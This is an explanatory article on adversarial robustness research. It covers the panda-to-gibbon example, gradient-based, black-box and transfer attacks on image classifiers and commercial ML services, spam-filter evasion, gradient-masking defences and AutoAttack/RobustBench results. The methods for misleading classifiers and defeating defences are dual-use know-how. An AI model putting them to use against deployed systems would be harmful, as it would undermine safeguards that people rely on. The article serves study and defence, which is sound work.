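# Adversarial robustness research and what it shows about machine understanding

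## What adversarial robustness research studies and why it is linked to understanding

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone is trying to make it give wrong ones. Researchers look for inputs that mislead a model, called adversarial examples, and for ways to build models that are harder to mislead. Much of the early work was about security, because people try to get past spam filters and virus scanners. Since about 2013, these failures have also served as evidence in the debate over whether a model that scores well on a test understands anything about what the test covers.

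The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a picture that GoogLeNet, a Google image-recognition network, labelled correctly. They changed the picture's pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

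### How a classifier learns and how people test it

GoogLeNet is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The computer stores the panda photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point (pixel). The network combines these with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce a probability for every label. Engineers start the parameters at random values, rather than setting them by hand, and run the network on training data, here photographs that people have labelled. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each result is with a single number. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. If the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives "panda" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

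To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly while the others stayed put. The program shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step many times with more photographs. An attacker can use the same calculation to raise the loss by changing the image. With the parameters fixed, the gradient with respect to the pixels shows which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss and make "panda" less probable. One step of this kind produced the gibbon picture.

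A network might do well on its training photographs by memorizing them, so engineers hold back other labelled photographs as a test set. The network's clean accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) introduces the subject with the assumption behind this score, which is that training and test images are drawn independently from the same source. If that holds, a high score is good evidence that the network will do well on more photographs of the same sort, but not on pictures that somebody has picked because the network gets them wrong. An attacker who has found one such picture can send it repeatedly, so a network with 99% clean accuracy may still be wrong every time that attacker uses it.

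### From spam filters to image networks

Adversarial robustness research began with work on email spam. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004 and complain that many later researchers thought it had started a decade afterwards with image networks, and so rediscovered things that specialists already knew. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spammers who added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. The paper treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game with costs on both sides. Every change has a cost for the spammer, who also has no reason to alter a message so much that it stops selling the product. Most later work sets a similar limit, letting the attacker change the input but not whatever makes the original answer correct.

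Spam filters of the time gave each word a weight, positive if it was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail, and blocked any message whose weights added up to more than a threshold. A spammer could therefore get a message through without removing anything, by adding enough words with negative weights to bring the total below the threshold. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested this on two types of filter, which they had trained on messages labelled by volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Adding 150 or fewer from a well-chosen list got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send trial messages and see which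 ones got through needed only 30 words.

Few people can have thought that a model that adds up word weights understood email, so results like these didn't change anyone's view of machine understanding. Goodfellow gives another reason why most researchers took little interest in adversarial examples before about 2013. Machine-learning models still made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that one more was no surprise. A strange mistake needed an explanation only after image networks began to match people on some standard tests.

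In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to the mistakes that image classifiers make when a photograph is slightly altered. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier the same year. For a photograph with pixel values *x* and a wrong label *l* of their choosing, Szegedy's team searched for the smallest change *r* that would make the classifier *f* produce that label, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the network had recognised every original correctly but labelled every altered version "ostrich".

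The networks failed on particular small changes that a person would ignore, but coped with much larger random disturbances, including some that would trouble a person. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. When random noise made the digits hardly readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly. They classified none correctly when a search had chosen the changes, even though these changes were many times smaller.

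They also found that an image altered to mislead one network sometimes misled another, which is now called transfer. To measure this, they split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different numbers of internal units. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. The researchers then altered test digits to mislead A and gave them to all three networks.

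| Change made to the test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that misleads A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about that size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change, enlarged (from 0.06 to 0.1 on average) | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Later writers often report that the same images fool different networks, but the table shows that this depends on the size of the changes. At the smallest size, the changes made for A hardly affected C. When enlarged, they made C misclassify 43% of the digits, while random noise of the same size caused errors on under 3%, a gap far too large to be chance. When two networks with no training images in common make the same error, it must have a shared source, whereas an error found in only one could be an accident of its training. The shared source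 may lie in the kind of data or the method of learning, and researchers have proposed competing explanations.

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do well on images it had never seen, yet be confused by images that looked just like them. They suggested that the misleading images might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as the rational numbers take up no length on the number line even though there is one as close as you like to any point. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such images occur.

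### The Potemkin village and the clever horse

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues linked these failures to understanding. They wrote that classifiers of this kind, even those with excellent test scores, "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label. They compared what the classifiers do learn to a Potemkin village, a painted front put up to impress, because it works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally. They found this particularly disappointing because many researchers had been using the internal states of image networks to measure how alike two pictures look to a person. That measure is faulty if a network puts two pictures that no one can tell apart in different classes.

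This goes further than the experiments, which established that GoogLeNet's labels differ from human labels on certain pictures. Concluding that the network lacks the concept of a panda also requires a view of what having the concept involves, which the passage does not give. Goodfellow and colleagues were criticizing what the usual training had produced, and they did not think the defect was permanent. They noted that much simpler classifiers have it too, that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists these changes, and that ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

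In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow made the same point with the story of Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering questions about arithmetic, the time on clocks and the composers of pieces of music by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay that grew out of a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. People first suspected the trainer of signalling, but Hans performed just as well with the trainer away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been tapping until the questioner's expression changed.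 The questioners gave this sign unintentionally, and Pfungst could not suppress it even when he tried.

As long as the questioner knew the answer, ordinary questions could not show whether the horse was doing the sum or watching the questioner's face, because both led to the same number of taps. Pfungst had to create a situation in which they led to different numbers. Goodfellow thinks adversarial examples do something similar for algorithms that "often get the right answer for the wrong reason", and hopes that studying them will help researchers build algorithms that do understand their tasks. The comparison is good up to a point, but Pfungst also found out what the horse was using. The gibbon picture shows that GoogLeNet makes mistakes, but not what it relies on when it classifies an image correctly.

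Researchers have identified the cue in some machine cases. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For each decision, the researchers mapped the pixels that had contributed most. In one classifier, a neural network, these pixels showed the horse and rider. In the other, which used an older technique, they were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but made almost no difference to the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly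 by the plain blue filling that the software had added at the edges of their pictures. A shortcut is a cue, like the tag or the blue filling, that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The test scores did not reveal either shortcut.

### Tests of machine cognition

A test of machine cognition is any procedure for inferring a mental ability, such as reasoning or comprehension, from how a machine answers questions. The most famous is the imitation game, which Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He meant this question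 to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too dependent on how people use the words.

Later tests resemble school exams. In a comprehension test, the machine answers questions about a passage and is scored on how many it gets right. Developers also report scores on exams written for people, such as intelligence tests and medical licensing exams. A person's score indicates more than how they did on that exam, because examiners know roughly how people arrive at their answers. Mitchell argues that this knowledge does not apply to machines. A model's training data may have included the questions, or similar ones from which it pieced together an answer, or the model may have used a shortcut that no human candidate would notice.

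Mitchell's group gave people and three AI models available in 2025 a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Solvers had to state the rule as well as produce the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. On one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a model described its rule in terms of the code numbers that stood for the colours, which the puzzle's designer had meant to be arbitrary. Counting only correct grids would therefore make the models look closer to people than their stated rules suggest.

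In both tests of cognition and robustness research, a good score on ordinary questions does not show how the model reached its answers. To find out, researchers have to ask less ordinary questions, often ones designed to make the model fail.

Whether a model can be made to fail is a separate question from what the failure shows about what the model has learned. One altered panda image is enough to show that a model can fail, but a fruitless search is weaker evidence that it cannot, because a better search might have succeeded. The altered panda is only a starting point for answering the second question. People see two equal lines as unequal when arrowheads at the ends point different ways, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot see. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how psychologists have used such illusions to learn which assumptions human vision makes.

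A wrong answer may also have little to do with the ability being tested. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, the ability a system has, and performance, what it does on a given test. In its example, a language model may fail a test of whether it can track another person's mistaken belief because it can't reply in the required format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the correct ending of the test story.

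## How a misleading input is found

Szegedy's team found its altered photographs by search, and most later methods follow similar steps. The attacker picks an input that the network labels correctly and sets a limit on how much it may change. A program then uses the gradient to move the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and checks the network's label. It repeats this with a new gradient each time until the label changes or it has used up its allotted steps.

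As with spam, the change to the input must leave the correct answer the same. If someone paints a yield symbol on a stop sign, a classifier that labels it "yield" has made no mistake, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*.

### Measuring the size of a change

For images, the limit is usually a norm, which is a single number for the size of the whole change. Let *r* be the change, with one entry *r*ᵢ for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three measures in wide use. One simply counts the altered pixels. The other two are more common in what follows:

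- The maximum-change norm, ‖*r*‖∞ = max |*r*ᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value. Under a limit of 0.01, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.01.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖*r*‖₂ = √(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₙ²), is the straight-line distance between the two images, treating each as a point with one coordinate per pixel value.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on which of these norms is used. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a maximum change of 0.25 and a Euclidean distance of 7. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures, so it is the larger change by maximum change but much the smaller by Euclidean distance. Carlini and Wagner note that no such measure perfectly matches what people see as similar. A small norm is a convenient but sometimes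 poor substitute for "looks the same to a person".

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture in a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *y* the correct label, *θ* the network's parameters and *L* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* has one entry for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Each pixel value then moves by *ε*, the largest change allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda, *ε* was 0.007.

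The attacker can ignore the sizes of the gradient's entries, even though some pixels affect the loss much more than others, because the maximum-change norm limits each pixel separately. Changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another, so the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full amount allowed. A higher loss makes a mistake more likely but doesn't guarantee one, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out, so the attacker still has to check the label.

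A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, its weights have an average size of 0.1 (some positive, some negative), and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 10,000 add 10. If the model labels images with scores below zero "panda" and those with scores above zero "gibbon", an image of a panda that scored −5 now scores +5 and is labeled "gibbon".

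Now suppose that the 10,000 changes are the same size, but a coin toss decides the direction of each. About half push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. Because the coin tosses are independent, the products of different changes average out to zero, and the average square of the total is just the sum of the individual squares, 10,000 × 0.001². The square root of that is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, so random changes would typically move the panda's score from −5 to around −4.9 or −5.1.

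With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the worst-case change moves the score by *εmn*, while random changes move it by about *εm*√*n*. The ratio is √*n*, which is 10 for a model with 100 inputs, 100 for one with 10,000 and 1,000 for one with a million, even though no single input changes by more than *ε*. (If the weights differ a lot in size, the random figure is somewhat larger and the ratio smaller.) Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor way to find out what a deliberately chosen change can do.

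Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly close to an ordinary image, and they offered the success of their one-step method as evidence. When they applied it to MNIST digits with a limit of 0.25, a shallow classifier, which has no layers between the pixels and the scores for the ten digits, misclassified 99.9% of the images and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper type whose units each pass on the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average probability of 97.6% for its wrong answers.

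Those results date from 2014, and the changes were far larger than the panda's. A shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, which is easy to see, whereas the altered panda photograph looks untouched. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the limit by arguing that each MNIST pixel is roughly either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits without difficulty.

### Taking many small steps

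The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the image at which the program computed it. In a network whose loss curves sharply, one big step may go past the best point or head in a direction that soon stops helping. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used a version with several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard way of optimizing something within fixed limits:

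*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ₖ, *y*))]

The image after *k* steps is *x*ₖ, and *α* is the size of one step. The program computes a new gradient at each *x*ₖ. Π is projection, which moves the result to the nearest permitted image. Under a maximum-change limit, projection brings any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back to within *ε* of its original value, and keeps every value between black and white. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3. Without projection, 40 steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 0.4, which is over the limit.

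Mądry and colleagues began each search at a random point within the limit, rather than at the original image. To see how much the starting point mattered, they ran the search from 100,000 random starts for each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The final losses for each original image were close together, with no outliers, but the searches ended at very different images, about as far apart as two points picked at random within the limit. Many different misleading images therefore surround a single image, and the search finds them fairly easily. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method relying only on the gradient would find much higher losses, though they accepted that a few isolated points with much higher losses might exist.

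Misleading images also do not always depend on exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues showed altered images to an image classifier through a phone camera. The camera changed the pixels in ways that were not accounted for in the search for those images, but many of them still misled the classifier.

### Choosing the wrong answer, and finding the smallest change

In an untargeted search, any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted search, the attacker picks a wrong label *t* in advance. The program calculates the loss as if *t* were correct and changes the image to lower it. This only requires replacing *y* with *t* in the formula and the plus sign with a minus. Wiyatno and colleagues explain why the difference between the two searches matters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two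 similar breeds, and an untargeted search may only swap one for the other. A targeted search can aim for a more serious mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

Carlini and Wagner compared several methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a Google network, had labelled correctly. They ran the gradient sign methods with different limits and recorded the smallest limit that worked. The table gives the share of photographs on which each method succeeded, with the average maximum change in brackets.

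| Label the attacker wanted | One gradient sign step | Repeated gradient sign steps | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) |
| A wrong label picked at random | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.01) | 100% (0.006) |
| The least likely label | 0% | 98% (0.03) | 100% (0.01) |

One step was enough to make the network give a wrong answer, but rarely a particular one chosen in advance. Almost any wrong answer could in fact be chosen, though a researcher who had tried only the one-step method might have concluded that none could. The smallest changes in the table are about one level out of the 256 that an ordinary image file has for each pixel value.

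Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that works, instead of the highest loss within a set limit. Szegedy's team had done the same in 2013, but with a less effective formula. In the Euclidean version, the program searches for the change *δ* that minimizes

‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)

Carlini and Wagner's method minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the square of the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one, which keeps the change small. The second is a function *f*, which penalizes failure to reach the target label, multiplied by a positive constant *c*, which sets how much success counts compared with closeness. The function uses the raw scores that the network calculates for each label before converting them to probabilities. It equals the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, or zero if the target is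 already ahead. If *c* is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, but if *c* is too large, the image reaches the target label with a bigger change than it needs. The program therefore repeats the whole process with different values of *c*, using a binary search (narrowing the range by trying values in between) to find the smallest one that succeeds.

They tried seven versions of *f*, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst. Versions based on the target label's probability did badly because this probability hardly responds to small changes near the original image. Its slope there was about one in a million, compared with about a half near the closest misleading image, so a value of *c* large enough to start the search was far too large later on. The raw scores change much more evenly between the two images. A nearly flat slope can also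 make a search fail completely, because a computer may round a tiny gradient to zero, leaving the program with no direction to follow even if a misleading image is close by.

A successful search of this kind gives an upper bound on the distance from the original image to the nearest misleading one. If the program finds a misleading image at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the nearest one may be closer but can't be farther away. Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean method searches better than earlier ones, but it typically took 10 to 100 times as long, though never more than a few minutes per image.

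### Searching without seeing inside the model

All these methods need the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the network's parameters. Companies often keep the parameters private and let customers send inputs and receive answers. An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient from the answers, or find an input that misleads a different model and try it on the company's.

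Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient by changing all the pixel values at once. Changing them one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of queries for a single step, because Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colours each, or 268,203 values. Their program adds a faint random pattern to the image and records the target label's probability, then subtracts the same pattern from the original image and records the probability again. The higher of the two probabilities shows roughly which way to change the image. The program weights each pattern by the difference between the two probabilities, averages over many patterns and uses the result as the gradient in projected gradient descent.

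Against Inception v3, with a limit of 0.05 and randomly chosen target labels, this method succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624. For this case, Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture of the target class and gradually brought it closer to the original photograph, keeping the target label on top throughout. When the attacker could see no probabilities, their program made many noisy copies of an image and used the share that kept the target label as a rough substitute for the probability. This took a median of 2.7 million queries and worked on 90% of images. Simpler methods can also work when probabilities are available. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) repeatedly picked a random direction from a fixed set and added it to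 the image or subtracted it. Their method took fewer than 20 lines of code.

The other approach uses transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the hidden one, uses the substitute's gradient to search for misleading inputs and submits them to the hidden model. To train the substitute, the attacker starts with a few examples, such as ten images of each digit, and asks the hidden model to label them. After training the substitute on these labels, the attacker shifts each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, asks the hidden model to label the new images and trains again. This concentrates the queries where the two models are most likely to disagree. The substitute failed to learn from queries chosen by adding random noise.

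Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained through three companies' online services, without being told how the models worked. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the images made with the substitute, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The substitute could be a different kind of model from the target; for Amazon and Google it was a simple linear classifier.

Transfer is less dependable than these figures may suggest. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report tests of five kinds of model on MNIST. The share of misleading images that transferred ranged from under 1% to 100%, depending on which model the images came from and which one they were tested on. Ilyas and colleagues add that transfer often fails in targeted searches, where the second model has to make the same mistake as the first, which is harder to cause than a mistake of any kind.

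### Why text is harder to search

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Language models turn each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers, and a program can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient usually leads to a list that matches no word. The program can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but it then has to try actual words. It can't try every combination, because a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has about 670 billion billion versions.

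It is also harder to limit the changes so that the correct answer stays the same. Changing one letter turns "The drug is now safe for children" into "The drug is not safe for children", and a model's answer should change accordingly. Replacing "film" with "movie" changes the whole word but almost none of the meaning. The number of altered letters or words is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed, and somebody usually has to read the results or check them another way. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's study largely avoided this problem by adding words to a message and leaving the sales pitch intact. A similar restriction applies to programs that attack virus scanners, because the altered virus must still run and do its damage.

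### Images that look like nothing

A search can start from random images instead of ordinary inputs, as in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). In each round, a program randomly altered the images it had kept so far, and it kept a new image if the network gave it a higher probability for any label than it had given any earlier image. With a network that misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary MNIST digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like television static but were labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

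The same method worked less well on AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only about 22%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then had the program breed small formulas that calculated each pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce repeated or symmetrical patterns. The median rose to 88%, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. The researchers also got 99.99% confidence for mostly unrecognisable images by following the gradient, as in the searches above.

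Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. The formulas could produce them, since people on a website called Picbreeder had bred recognisable objects with the same kind of formula by choosing the images they liked. When the researchers instead selected images by AlexNet's confidence, the results usually had only a few features of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball or orange and blue for a starfish in the sea. Removing some copies of a repeated feature often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that such networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object.

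Their main explanation is that a classifier learns to tell its classes apart without learning what pictures of each class usually look like. Orange on blue may distinguish starfish from the other 999 classes well enough in ordinary photographs. AlexNet had no label for "none of these", but it also didn't spread its probability thinly over many labels for these images, as it could have.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the missing label. They retrained the networks with the bred images in a class of their own, then bred new ones. On MNIST this made no difference, even after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet the median confidence for new images fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, so it had learned at least partly to detect the style of images the formulas produce.

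## How robustness is measured and improved

To measure how often a network fails, researchers search for a misleading version of every image in a test set and count the images for which they find none. The count depends on what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network, so researchers first fix these conditions in a threat model. In the most common threat model for CIFAR-10, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.

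### Robust accuracy

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. For *m* test images *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, a classifier *f* and a limit *ε*,

robust accuracy = (number of images for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*) / *m*

Leaving the image alone counts as a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

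Researchers cannot test every permitted change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Even if each value can change only in whole steps of 1/255, it has up to 17 settings, and the number of altered versions of one image has about 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore count an image as robust if their attacks fail on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives an upper bound on the true share of robust images, because a stronger, undiscovered attack might succeed.

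Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly when nobody has altered them. An attack makes it mislabel 250 of these, which leaves 700. The clean accuracy is 95% and the measured robust accuracy is 70%. Another attack then succeeds on 60 of the remaining 700, so only 640 survive both, and the measured robust accuracy falls to 64%. The new attack may be weaker overall than the old one and still lower the figure, as long as it succeeds on some images where the old one failed. It can't raise the figure, because an image that the old attack altered successfully is still a failure. The true robust accuracy could be 64%, 30% or zero. (Some papers report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of correctly labelled images that the attacks changed. Here that is 310 out of 950, or 33%.)

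### Defences that hid their gradients

Many early defences were far less robust than first measured. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a proof of robustness. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six to about 0% and partly broke a seventh. All seven had made the gradient useless to an attacker, but images that could fool the network still existed.

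A simple defence of this type might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the loss and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then stalls, but the network itself hasn't changed, and misleading images may be just as close to the original as before. Changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56, for example, raises the value the network receives from 0.5 to 0.6.

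The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other ways a defence can hide its gradient. It may alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may feed its own output back in many times, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control as the program works backwards through the repetitions.

Athalye and colleagues found a way round each of these. Against rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximate but usually points in a useful direction. Against random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Against a long loop, the attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient doesn't pass through the loop.

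Attacks like these, designed around a particular defence, are called adaptive attacks. Defences need to be tested against them because the threat model allows for an attacker who knows how the defence works. If a defence has withstood only standard attacks, those attacks may simply be poorly suited to it. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a University of Maryland team that used an image-generating network to rebuild each picture without the fine noise that most attacks add. The defence was hard to fool until another team warped the images on a larger scale.

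### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Adaptive attacks take skill and time to design, and researchers design them differently, so their results are hard to compare. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the usual test for the best robust classifiers. Two of its attacks are versions of projected gradient descent. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It doesn't use the gradient, so it can reveal when a network appears robust only because its gradient is hidden. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

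RobustBench, a public ranking, runs AutoAttack on networks that researchers submit and makes many of them available for others to test. It excludes networks that behave randomly, have zero gradients, or run an optimization loop on each input, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

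AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by enough to change which network ranks first. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. The leading CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and with this step added, AutoAttack gave 75.28%, an apparent record. But the step also interfered with the gradient, and an attack that worked around this reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. RobustBench lists larger drops. One network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with images made for a different network, and another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after a longer search. Three defences with clean accuracies of around 90% have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

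This table gives the highest robust accuracy in the ranking for each year of publication, for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
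| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network was still first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026. That ranking contains nothing published after 2024, so the standstill may partly reflect fewer submissions rather than a lack of progress. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench dates from 2023 and has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

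Small differences in robust accuracy between papers mean little, even when both used AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, tested networks on a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures were about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. A robust accuracy also applies to only one threat model. MultiRobustBench, a separate ranking, tests networks against nine kinds of change, including stretching the image and shifting its colours, at 20 strengths each.

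### Training on misleading inputs

Almost all the networks in the ranking learned through adversarial training, in which a program attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues put the aim into a formula:

min over *θ* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

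Inside the square brackets, the attacker looks for the permitted change *δ* that maximizes the loss *L* for an image *x* with correct label *y*. E is the average over all images and labels. The trainer chooses the parameters *θ* that minimize this average worst-case loss. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max".

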